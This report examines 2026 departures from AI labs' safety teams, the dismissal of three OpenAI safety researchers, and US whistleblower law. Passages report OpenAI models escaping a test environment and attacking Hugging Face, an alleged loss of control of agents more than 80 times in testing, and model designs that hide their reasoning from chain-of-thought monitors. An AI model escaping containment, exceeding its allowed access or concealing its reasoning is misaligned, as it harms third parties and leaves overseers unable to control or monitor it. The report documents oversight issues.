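A few people leave on principle. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no competitor would be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider demanding different conditions.

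Coxon's motive is easier to believe than most, because he gave up his unvested Anthropic shares two months before the company listed. Two former colleagues who stayed at Anthropic replied. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

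People who share Coxon's fears therefore disagree about whether leaving helps. Those who believe a less careful company would take Anthropic's place have a reason to stay and make the work safer, while those who believe Anthropic's participation speeds up the race have a reason to leave. More than 1,300 employees of the leading labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, but only a handful have publicly resigned over the issue. Most worried employees evidently prefer to stay and complain, though their shares and salaries make staying more comfortable. Several leaders of safety teams have also resigned on principle.

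### What companies do to keep people

The simplest method is to pay people to stay. OpenAI offered researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra shares worth $20 million or more, to stop them joining Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Reuters figures cited in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). Because such offers go to people who already have a rival offer, they encourage everyone else to get one. Amodei avoided that problem by refusing to match Meta's offers, but he risked losing the people Meta wanted most.

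Shorter vesting cliffs, which OpenAI and xAI adopted, attract recruits but don't help keep them. Long vesting schedules still help keep employees, because those who leave lose their unvested shares.

DeepMind has also used contracts, reportedly barring some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after leaving and paying them their normal salaries while they did not work. A year away sets a researcher back seriously in a field that moves this fast, and makes them less useful to the new employer. The contracts also distort the statistics, because researchers may still list DeepMind as their employer during that time. Some of the departures in Zeki's 2026 figures could be decisions from 2025.

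Anthropic tries to select people who would stay for reasons other than money. It reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its shares fell to zero (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*). Candidates can easily guess the answer the company wants, so the question probably screens out only unusually frank candidates. Amodei has reportedly worried that newcomers are joining for the money.

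Money is now a powerful reason to stay at Anthropic. On 30 September 2026, holders of the company's share options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested. They have to keep working there to receive the other $46 billion. That would average nearly $9 million each across 5,300 employees, although early hires hold far more than recent ones. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, told CNN that very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would be giving up, according to *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report of the interview in Tiền Phong. Benson's company profits from interest in such shares, but the incentive is clear without his account.

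The same wealth could eventually encourage people to leave, since somebody with $50 million in vested shares can retire, start a company or resign on principle with little personal sacrifice. Anthropic had already let selected shareholders, including employees, sell about $4.7 billion of shares in April, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). On 19 November, the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures. Employees could sell only 10 percent of their holdings that day and may sell up to another 35 percent once the company reports its results for 2026, so any exodus is more likely to begin after that than in the first weeks of trading.

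## What has happened to the companies' safety teams?

Since 2024 OpenAI has broken up three teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI, and arguably a fourth. In July 2026 it put its safety and research teams under one vice-president, and four people who had led parts of its safety or ethics work left that summer. Former xAI employees say the company's tiny safety team no longer exists. Anthropic has lost some well-known safety researchers, but there are no reports of it closing a team. There is hardly any public information about what has happened to Google DeepMind's safety teams.

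### Superalignment and the departures of 2024

In 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-founder, ran it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In posts quoted in Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*, he wrote that he had joined because he expected OpenAI to be the best place in the world to do safety research. But he had long disagreed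 with its leaders about priorities, and thought the company was devoting too few resources to preparing for more powerful AI. Later that month he joined Anthropic.

Other safety staff were leaving OpenAI too. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo thought the staff who left were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, rather than coordinating their departures.

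If those 14 people left over eight months, they left much faster than OpenAI's staff as a whole. The company's two-year retention implies that 18 percent of staff leave each year, and at that rate a group of 30 would have lost about four people in eight months. Kokotajlo was a critic, he decided who counted, and he had left four months before he gave the number. But Goldman named eight people who left, besides Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo himself, so Kokotajlo's number can't be far off. It doesn't account for anyone OpenAI may have hired to do similar work.

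According to Kokotajlo, some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could keep working on similar projects, so the work continued on a smaller scale. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record. It had set up a committee to advise on safety decisions, and that August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

How much the departures mattered depends partly on whether one thinks AGI is near. The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought worries about AGI were overhyped and AGI itself was decades away. Even if they are right, the departures were a loss, because some of the best methods for keeping ordinary chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people studying AGI.

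### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Five months after Superalignment ended, Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved that team too. Part of its work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where the rest of the staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). One close colleague resigned soon afterwards and gave the team's end as a reason.

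Brundage left partly over what he could publish. Kokotajlo had already described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. Researchers at Google DeepMind made a similar complaint, and tighter rules on papers came before departures there too.

A month before AGI Readiness ended, OpenAI announced another team, Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam. It lasted 16 months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven staff to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Achiam told Platformer that the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

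OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had a different job from Superalignment, although The Next Web calls it the successor. Superalignment did research and was promised a fifth of the company's computing power. Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit everybody, and had seven people in a company of several thousand. Closing it probably harmed technical research much less than the departures of 2024 did.

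OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and AGI Readiness when their leaders resigned, although it could have promoted somebody or hired a replacement. It closed Mission Alignment while the team's leader, Achiam, was still there and willing to take another post. He stayed for five more months and left in July 2026, after nearly nine years at OpenAI. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a brief digest of a Wired article, reports that he told staff that no single incident was behind his decision and that he would keep working on safe AI outside the major labs.

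### The merger of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. His teams worked on how models behave and tested them for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 he told staff he was leaving, just after a reorganisation had placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously a vice-president of research and head of alignment (the work of getting models to do what their developers intend), became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, replaced Heidecke as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

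Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster, and so faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen thus directly attributed the change in how the company organises safety to the pace of work. Fast dismissal played no part in it. News reports gave no reason for Heidecke's exit. He may have disliked working under a new layer of management, or grown tired after two years in a hard job.

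Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left within a year of joining, and her exit became public in August. She was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*). By then several former OpenAI staff had moved to Anthropic (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has since quit (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

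Leaders outside safety were also leaving OpenAI. By August, twelve executives had left that year, by Business Insider's count, including the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and the chief executive's deputy. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that the company was changing its leadership before an expected stock market listing, and that one source described the wider departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI is "pretty much always leaving", but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety checks to launch products faster.

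Safety teams therefore lost their leaders in a year when sales and operations also lost theirs. The 2024 figures were more worrying, because safety researchers were then leaving several times faster than everyone else. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Preparedness team judged whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. Its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become an intern on one of the company's healthcare projects. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from the newsletter Obsolete, reported that OpenAI had put all such decisions under a Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal chaired. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

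Five months later, OpenAI disbanded the team, according to the Financial Times. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and quoted an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that separate research leaders now covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, and that they all reported to Jain.

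The two sides disagree mostly about wording. Both accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for each danger. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to work on self-improving AI. The Next Web objected that no single team now sees all the risks, but Jain presumably does if the subject leaders report to her. It matters more whether she has enough people to compare risks across subjects, and whether anybody below her can insist on a halt.

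The change looked worse because it came a few weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. But in early August, after the split, OpenAI slowed work on a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability. OpenAI did not say who made that decision, but either the old team's work survived the reorganisation or someone else took it on.

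### Inside research, or apart from it

OpenAI defends the merger by arguing that safety staff should help shape a model from the start. Chen said he wanted them to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. If they see a model only at the end, the choices that made it unsafe may be months old and hard to reverse. The Next Web adds that colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central risk team and forgetting them, because the people who write the assessments don't build the models.

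Critics reply that someone has to be able to say no to a launch. The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, pointed out that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, whose job is to produce better models. That gives them less leverage to delay a launch than if they reported directly to the company's top leadership. According to The Next Web, though, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, so Heidecke's teams may not have had much independence to lose.

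Whether a safety team works better as a separate group or inside research depends on how much being close to the work helps and how much influence the team loses by being there. Nobody outside the labs has measured either. As a rough example, suppose a separate team gets 30 percent of serious problems fixed during development and blocks 60 percent of the rest before launch, so 28 percent get through. A team inside research might get 60 percent fixed early but, with less power to object, block only 30 percent of the rest, which also lets 28 percent through.

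Shorter release cycles favour the merger, since a separate team that gets a week to test a finished model won't block much, but commercial pressure is a reason to keep the team independent. The case for merging also depends on the kind of danger. Developers can correct a habit of deceiving users during training, if someone notices it in time. They can't always remove a talent for hacking, which may come with being good at programming. They then have to decide whether to release the model, and to whom, and the power to refuse matters more for that decision than early involvement. So the merger seems easier to defend for alignment, Glaese's old field, than for the work that Preparedness did.

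OpenAI slowed Astra in August and held back another model in late September, which counts somewhat in the merger's favour. But the company was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, with 42 state attorneys general investigating it, so it is unclear how the same people would act with less scrutiny and a rival about to launch.

OpenAI has since described other checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. It sets out safeguards for each stage, from isolating models during research to monitoring those that staff use internally and guarding against misuse by customers. It also covers the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. Directors do not report to Chen, so the committee could in principle provide some of the independence that the critics want, but it would still rely mostly on what Glaese's staff chose to tell it.

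### xAI: "everyone's job is safety"

xAI never had much of a safety team to lose. For most of 2025 the team meant to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three people, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. A former engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI over his dismissal that September, which he blames on his complaints about safety, as Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported.

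On 10 February 2026 Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI who led research and safety, announced that he was leaving. Tony Wu, another co-founder, had announced his own departure the day before, which left six of the original twelve. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted at least six other researchers who had left in the previous few weeks. Elon Musk, who runs the company, then divided it into four groups that would work on the Grok chatbot, video, coding, and a project to simulate whole companies with AI agents. He said the change was meant to speed up the work and had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether Ba was one of them. In his farewell post, Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team".

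Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, spoke to two former employees who blamed the company's attitude to safety. One said xAI had let the safety team go and that hardly any review of its models remained beyond basic filters, such as those for child abuse images. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. The other said xAI did no safety work at all and that Musk regarded such work as a form of censorship.

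Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quote the same two people, so the many articles that week added no new witnesses. Both spoke anonymously, and at least one had left before the restructuring. Field also noted that Musk's new organisation chart did not mention a safety team, but this is weak evidence by itself because a chart of four large groups could easily omit a team of two or three.

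The best reason to believe the claims about xAI's safety team is Musk's reply, which defended having no safety department. "Everyone's job is safety," he wrote, in remarks reproduced in MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). He argued that Tesla and SpaceX have no big separate safety department and still make the safest cars and rockets, and that such departments are often "fake" and exist to reassure outsiders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, noted that Musk had not addressed the claim that engineers sent changes straight to users. Mowshowitz also wrote that the safety team "has left", whereas Field's source said xAI had let it go. The team was so small that a couple of resignations would have emptied it.

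Musk's argument goes further than OpenAI's. At OpenAI, safety staff moved closer to the engineers but kept their jobs and titles, whereas Musk would leave safety work to the engineers. His comparison with cars and rockets is weak. Carmakers must meet federal safety standards and SpaceX needs a government licence to launch, so outsiders check the work even if no internal department does. In February 2026, by contrast, no US agency had to approve a chatbot before its release.

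Musk has a point that a safety team without power is useless. Safety-minded employees at xAI had warned about sexualised images without effect, according to The Independent. But that could equally be a reason to give such employees more authority. The Independent also reported that xAI was trying to hire more safety experts, shortly before the February departures. In March Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Whether the rebuilt company has a safety team is not publicly known.

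### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on the day Wu left xAI. In his resignation letter he warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". According to Tech Brew, he planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

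Sharma doesn't accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse in the letter, which makes it hard to assess. He may have meant commercial pressure, or something closer to the strain and guilt that many people in this field describe. There is no sign that his team closed after he left.

Tech Brew grouped Sharma with Ba, Wu and Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, and wrote that people responsible for AI safety were leaving over ethical concerns. Only Sharma clearly fits that description. Ba had led safety work but gave no ethical reason for leaving, Wu ran a team working on reasoning, and Hitzig quit over advertising in ChatGPT.

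There seems to be no public count of Anthropic's safety staff, but the number has probably grown. The company's total staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If the safety teams kept the same share of staff, they grew as fast. Even if their share halved, they nearly tripled, and a few resignations would barely change their total. However, new hires cannot immediately replace someone like Sharma. Anthropic has lost safety staff to rivals too, such as Scandinaro, who moved to OpenAI.

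Even less is known about Google DeepMind. An anonymous employee told the Financial Times that colleagues had quit or taken sick leave, but did not say how many or which teams they were on. There are no reports of DeepMind closing a safety team, but that may be because little information gets out. Its reported non-compete contracts and publication delays could also keep outsiders from noticing for months that a team was shrinking.

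### Dismissed, resigned or moved?

| Team | Ended | Size | What happened to the leaders | What happened to the staff | Did the work go on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Within a group of about 30 | Resigned | Some resigned, others moved | Partly, in other teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Unknown | Resigned | Moved, at least one resigned | Partly, under the chief economist |
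| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | 7 | Moved, then resigned | Moved | "Wrapping up", according to its leader |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (disputed) | July 2026 | Unknown | Moved | Apparently all kept their jobs | Yes, divided by subject |
| xAI, safety team | By February 2026 | 2 or 3 in 2025 | Unclear | "Let go", according to one former employee | Hardly, according to former staff |

Only xAI is accused of dismissing a whole safety team. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026, but it ended its safety teams by reorganising them after or shortly before their leaders resigned. Most of what happened to safety work at OpenAI was therefore not a result of firing people.

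A reorganisation is gentler on staff because they keep their salaries, but it can still end a line of research by moving them to teams with other priorities. OpenAI's repeated reshuffles have frustrated its staff, according to the Financial Times report relayed by The Next Web. Achiam, Agarwal and Heidecke were among those who then resigned. Each had been at OpenAI for at least five years, which fits the pattern that Baron and colleagues found among long-serving staff in the 1990s.

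### Headcounts and unfinished projects

The public numbers on safety staff come from former employees, anonymous sources and a leak. They cover Kokotajlo's figure of 30 people in 2024, Mission Alignment's seven and xAI's two or three. None gives a lab's total for more than one year using the same definition, so they can't show whether safety work is growing or shrinking.

The merger will make it harder to count OpenAI's safety staff. A researcher under Glaese who spends a third of the week on safety tests could count as one safety employee, a third of one, or none. If OpenAI announced next year that its safety staff had doubled, it might have hired hundreds of people or just changed whom it included.

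Safety teams' budgets and computing power would be a useful check, since a company can give researchers a safety title without the means to do experiments. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power to its Superalignment team was unusually specific. Outsiders could not verify how much the team received, and OpenAI dissolved the team before there was much of a record to judge.

It is also hard to tell a finished project from an abandoned one. When Achiam said his team's research was wrapping up, he may have meant that the team had answered its questions, or that it had run out of time and support. Counting publications wouldn't settle this for outsiders because, according to French-Owen, most of OpenAI's safety work went unpublished even when teams were intact.

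In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations that test or study AI models, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors work in a secure space on site and can talk to employees, and the rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and when assessors may publish. The assessors do not depend on Chen for promotion, so they could notice if safety staff lacked the authority to object. But they are there to assess current models and safeguards, so a project that Superalignment dropped in 2024 would probably never come up.

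## Have safety researchers been dismissed for raising concerns?

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three believe OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outsiders. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak, a researcher, had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. About six weeks after firing him, OpenAI signed up METR for its assessment pilot. A former xAI engineer has taken a similar complaint to court, and there were earlier disputes at OpenAI and Google. Most of the evidence that would show who is right is still private.

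### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute began with a worry that developers would lose a way to check models for misbehavior. Today's strongest models write out their reasoning in steps before they answer, and developers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model plans to misbehave. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve the ability to read it. By summer 2026, people at several companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of what followed, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

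In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent the proposal to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending it. Meanwhile, METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

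On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

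Each reports being given a different reason. Korbak says the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Forlini. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he understood as an accusation that he had leaked its designs. Wang says she was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

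The three say they got nothing in writing. They all deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI's account has been consistent but vague. It first told staff that the three had shared information with "a third-party AI safety organization", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. A week later it told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR. It told NPR that all three had broken rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved Signal but that using the app was not the only reason. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account,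 which makes the reason she says she was given hard to understand. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the email, which she denies, or its real reason may have been something else.

On 8 October the three fired researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep using outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field.

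OpenAI agreed with all of this. In a memo to staff the day before, a research leader had "strongly" endorsed the recommendations and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. In its public reply, reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), OpenAI cited "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but declined to discuss individuals.

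Both accounts could be partly true, because a design that hides a model's reasoning is both valuable to competitors and worrying to safety researchers. A researcher who wants an outside expert's opinion of the danger has to describe the design at least roughly. The company can then say, perhaps sincerely, that it fired the researcher for sharing the design, not for raising the concern. Anthropic also sees a risk in sharing designs with outside experts. When it gave METR staff access close to an employee's, it told its own employees not to share model architectures with them.

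OpenAI also seems to have tolerated the opinion itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has publicly worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. July's open letter from lab employees took up the idea, and there are no reports that OpenAI punished its other staff who signed it. If the three lost their jobs over safety, it was probably because they took the argument outside the company.

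The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but the company included METR among the four assessors in its November pilot. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The three say the terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to some staff, and their pilots are short.

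On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI does not appear to have published any answers, and a letter from individual members cannot compel it to.

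### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early engineer and later led the team that built research tools for Grok. He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court in June 2026, nine months after losing his job. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that he claims retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages.

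Kim blames Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised him, and largely spares Elon Musk. His lawyers write that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him. They allege that Ba tried to avoid an EU-required safety audit of the coding model Grok Code 1 by misreporting figures, until Musk intervened. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, they also quote Ba as telling Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway". In mid-September 2025, Kim was about to present his safety findings to the company's leaders. Ba called him in first and said they should go their separate ways, without clearly explaining why, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026).

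xAI and SpaceX did not respond to reporters when Kim filed the suit, and it is unclear whether they have since answered in court. So far, the public has only Kim's version, written by lawyers whose job is to make it persuasive. The timing also suited him, since he filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing and about a week after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced him as its president.

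Still, the complaint names people, dates and a particular model, so xAI's own records could show parts of it to be false, and lawyers are usually careful with such claims. Blaming Ba instead of Musk both helps and hurts Kim's case. xAI would struggle to argue that Kim overstepped his job by pressing for tests that Musk wanted, but it could present the dismissal as a quarrel between two engineers, one of whom has since left.

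### Earlier disputes

OpenAI fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

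Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had also objected to a memo he sent the board warning that the company was poorly protected against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI #8* that the details come from Aschenbrenner alone.

Politics may also have played a part. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman as chief executive the previous November, and he did not appear to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The company could have had a real complaint about a document, a grudge against him and irritation at his memo all at once, and even its managers may not know which of these led to the dismissal.

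*OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), by the campaign group Demand Progress, cites another case from early 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed an executive responsible for safety policy after she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague. She called that false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

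Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020. She said Google fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had set conditions for staying and that it had accepted her resignation. Two months later it fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes Gebru's case as part of a pattern at several technology companies, in which executives lose interest in a team that studies harms, some of its members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and calls its work everybody's responsibility. OpenAI's reorganisations and Musk's statement that "everyone's job is safety" somewhat resemble this pattern.

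### What the law protects

Even at-will employers cannot dismiss people for illegal reasons. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, makes retaliation illegal when an employee has reported what they reasonably believe is a breach of state or federal law, or of a local rule. The report can go to a public agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. If the case reaches court, the burden of proof shifts in two steps:

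1. The employee has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not have been the main one.
2. The employer then has to show, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for a legitimate reason.

The second standard is hard to meet without records. Since 2024 the law has also presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can rebut the presumption. A company that fires someone in a single conversation, with nothing in writing, therefore takes a legal risk if that person recently made such a report.

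These rules have large gaps for AI safety because much of what worries researchers is legal. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for better protection in an open letter (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). One reason was that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, and few laws then covered the dangers they had in mind.

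California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, closes part of this gap. It applies to companies that train the largest models, and protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Reports can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate. Large companies must also offer an anonymous channel. SB 53 does not protect contractors, or engineers on ordinary product teams who notice the same danger.

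Neither law lists METR or Redwood Research as a recipient, so Korbak's and Balesni's messages to Greenblatt were probably unprotected, however careful they were. Korbak could argue, though, that he was only doing work OpenAI had assigned him. Both laws also let employers enforce reasonable trade secret rules.

If the three sued, they would do better to rely on what they said inside the company. Balesni discussed his proposal with a director and an executive less than 90 days before his dismissal, which could trigger the presumption. But he would have to persuade a court that a proposal about future designs counts as reporting a danger, and OpenAI would argue that it was part of an ordinary research debate.

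Kim cannot use SB 53 because he lost his job more than three months before it took effect, so he has to show that he reported a suspected breach of other laws. His most concrete allegation, about the EU audit, fits the general whistleblower statute badly because that statute refers to state, federal and local rules. His complaints that Grok would spread discrimination fit better because American law forbids some kinds of discrimination. This may be why his lawyers stress his warnings that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts.

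In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI staff who know something about the attack now have an obvious person to tell. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. An employee could provide the missing information under both of the state's laws.

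### The exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers also asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who counted the departures from OpenAI's safety staff that year, gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company.

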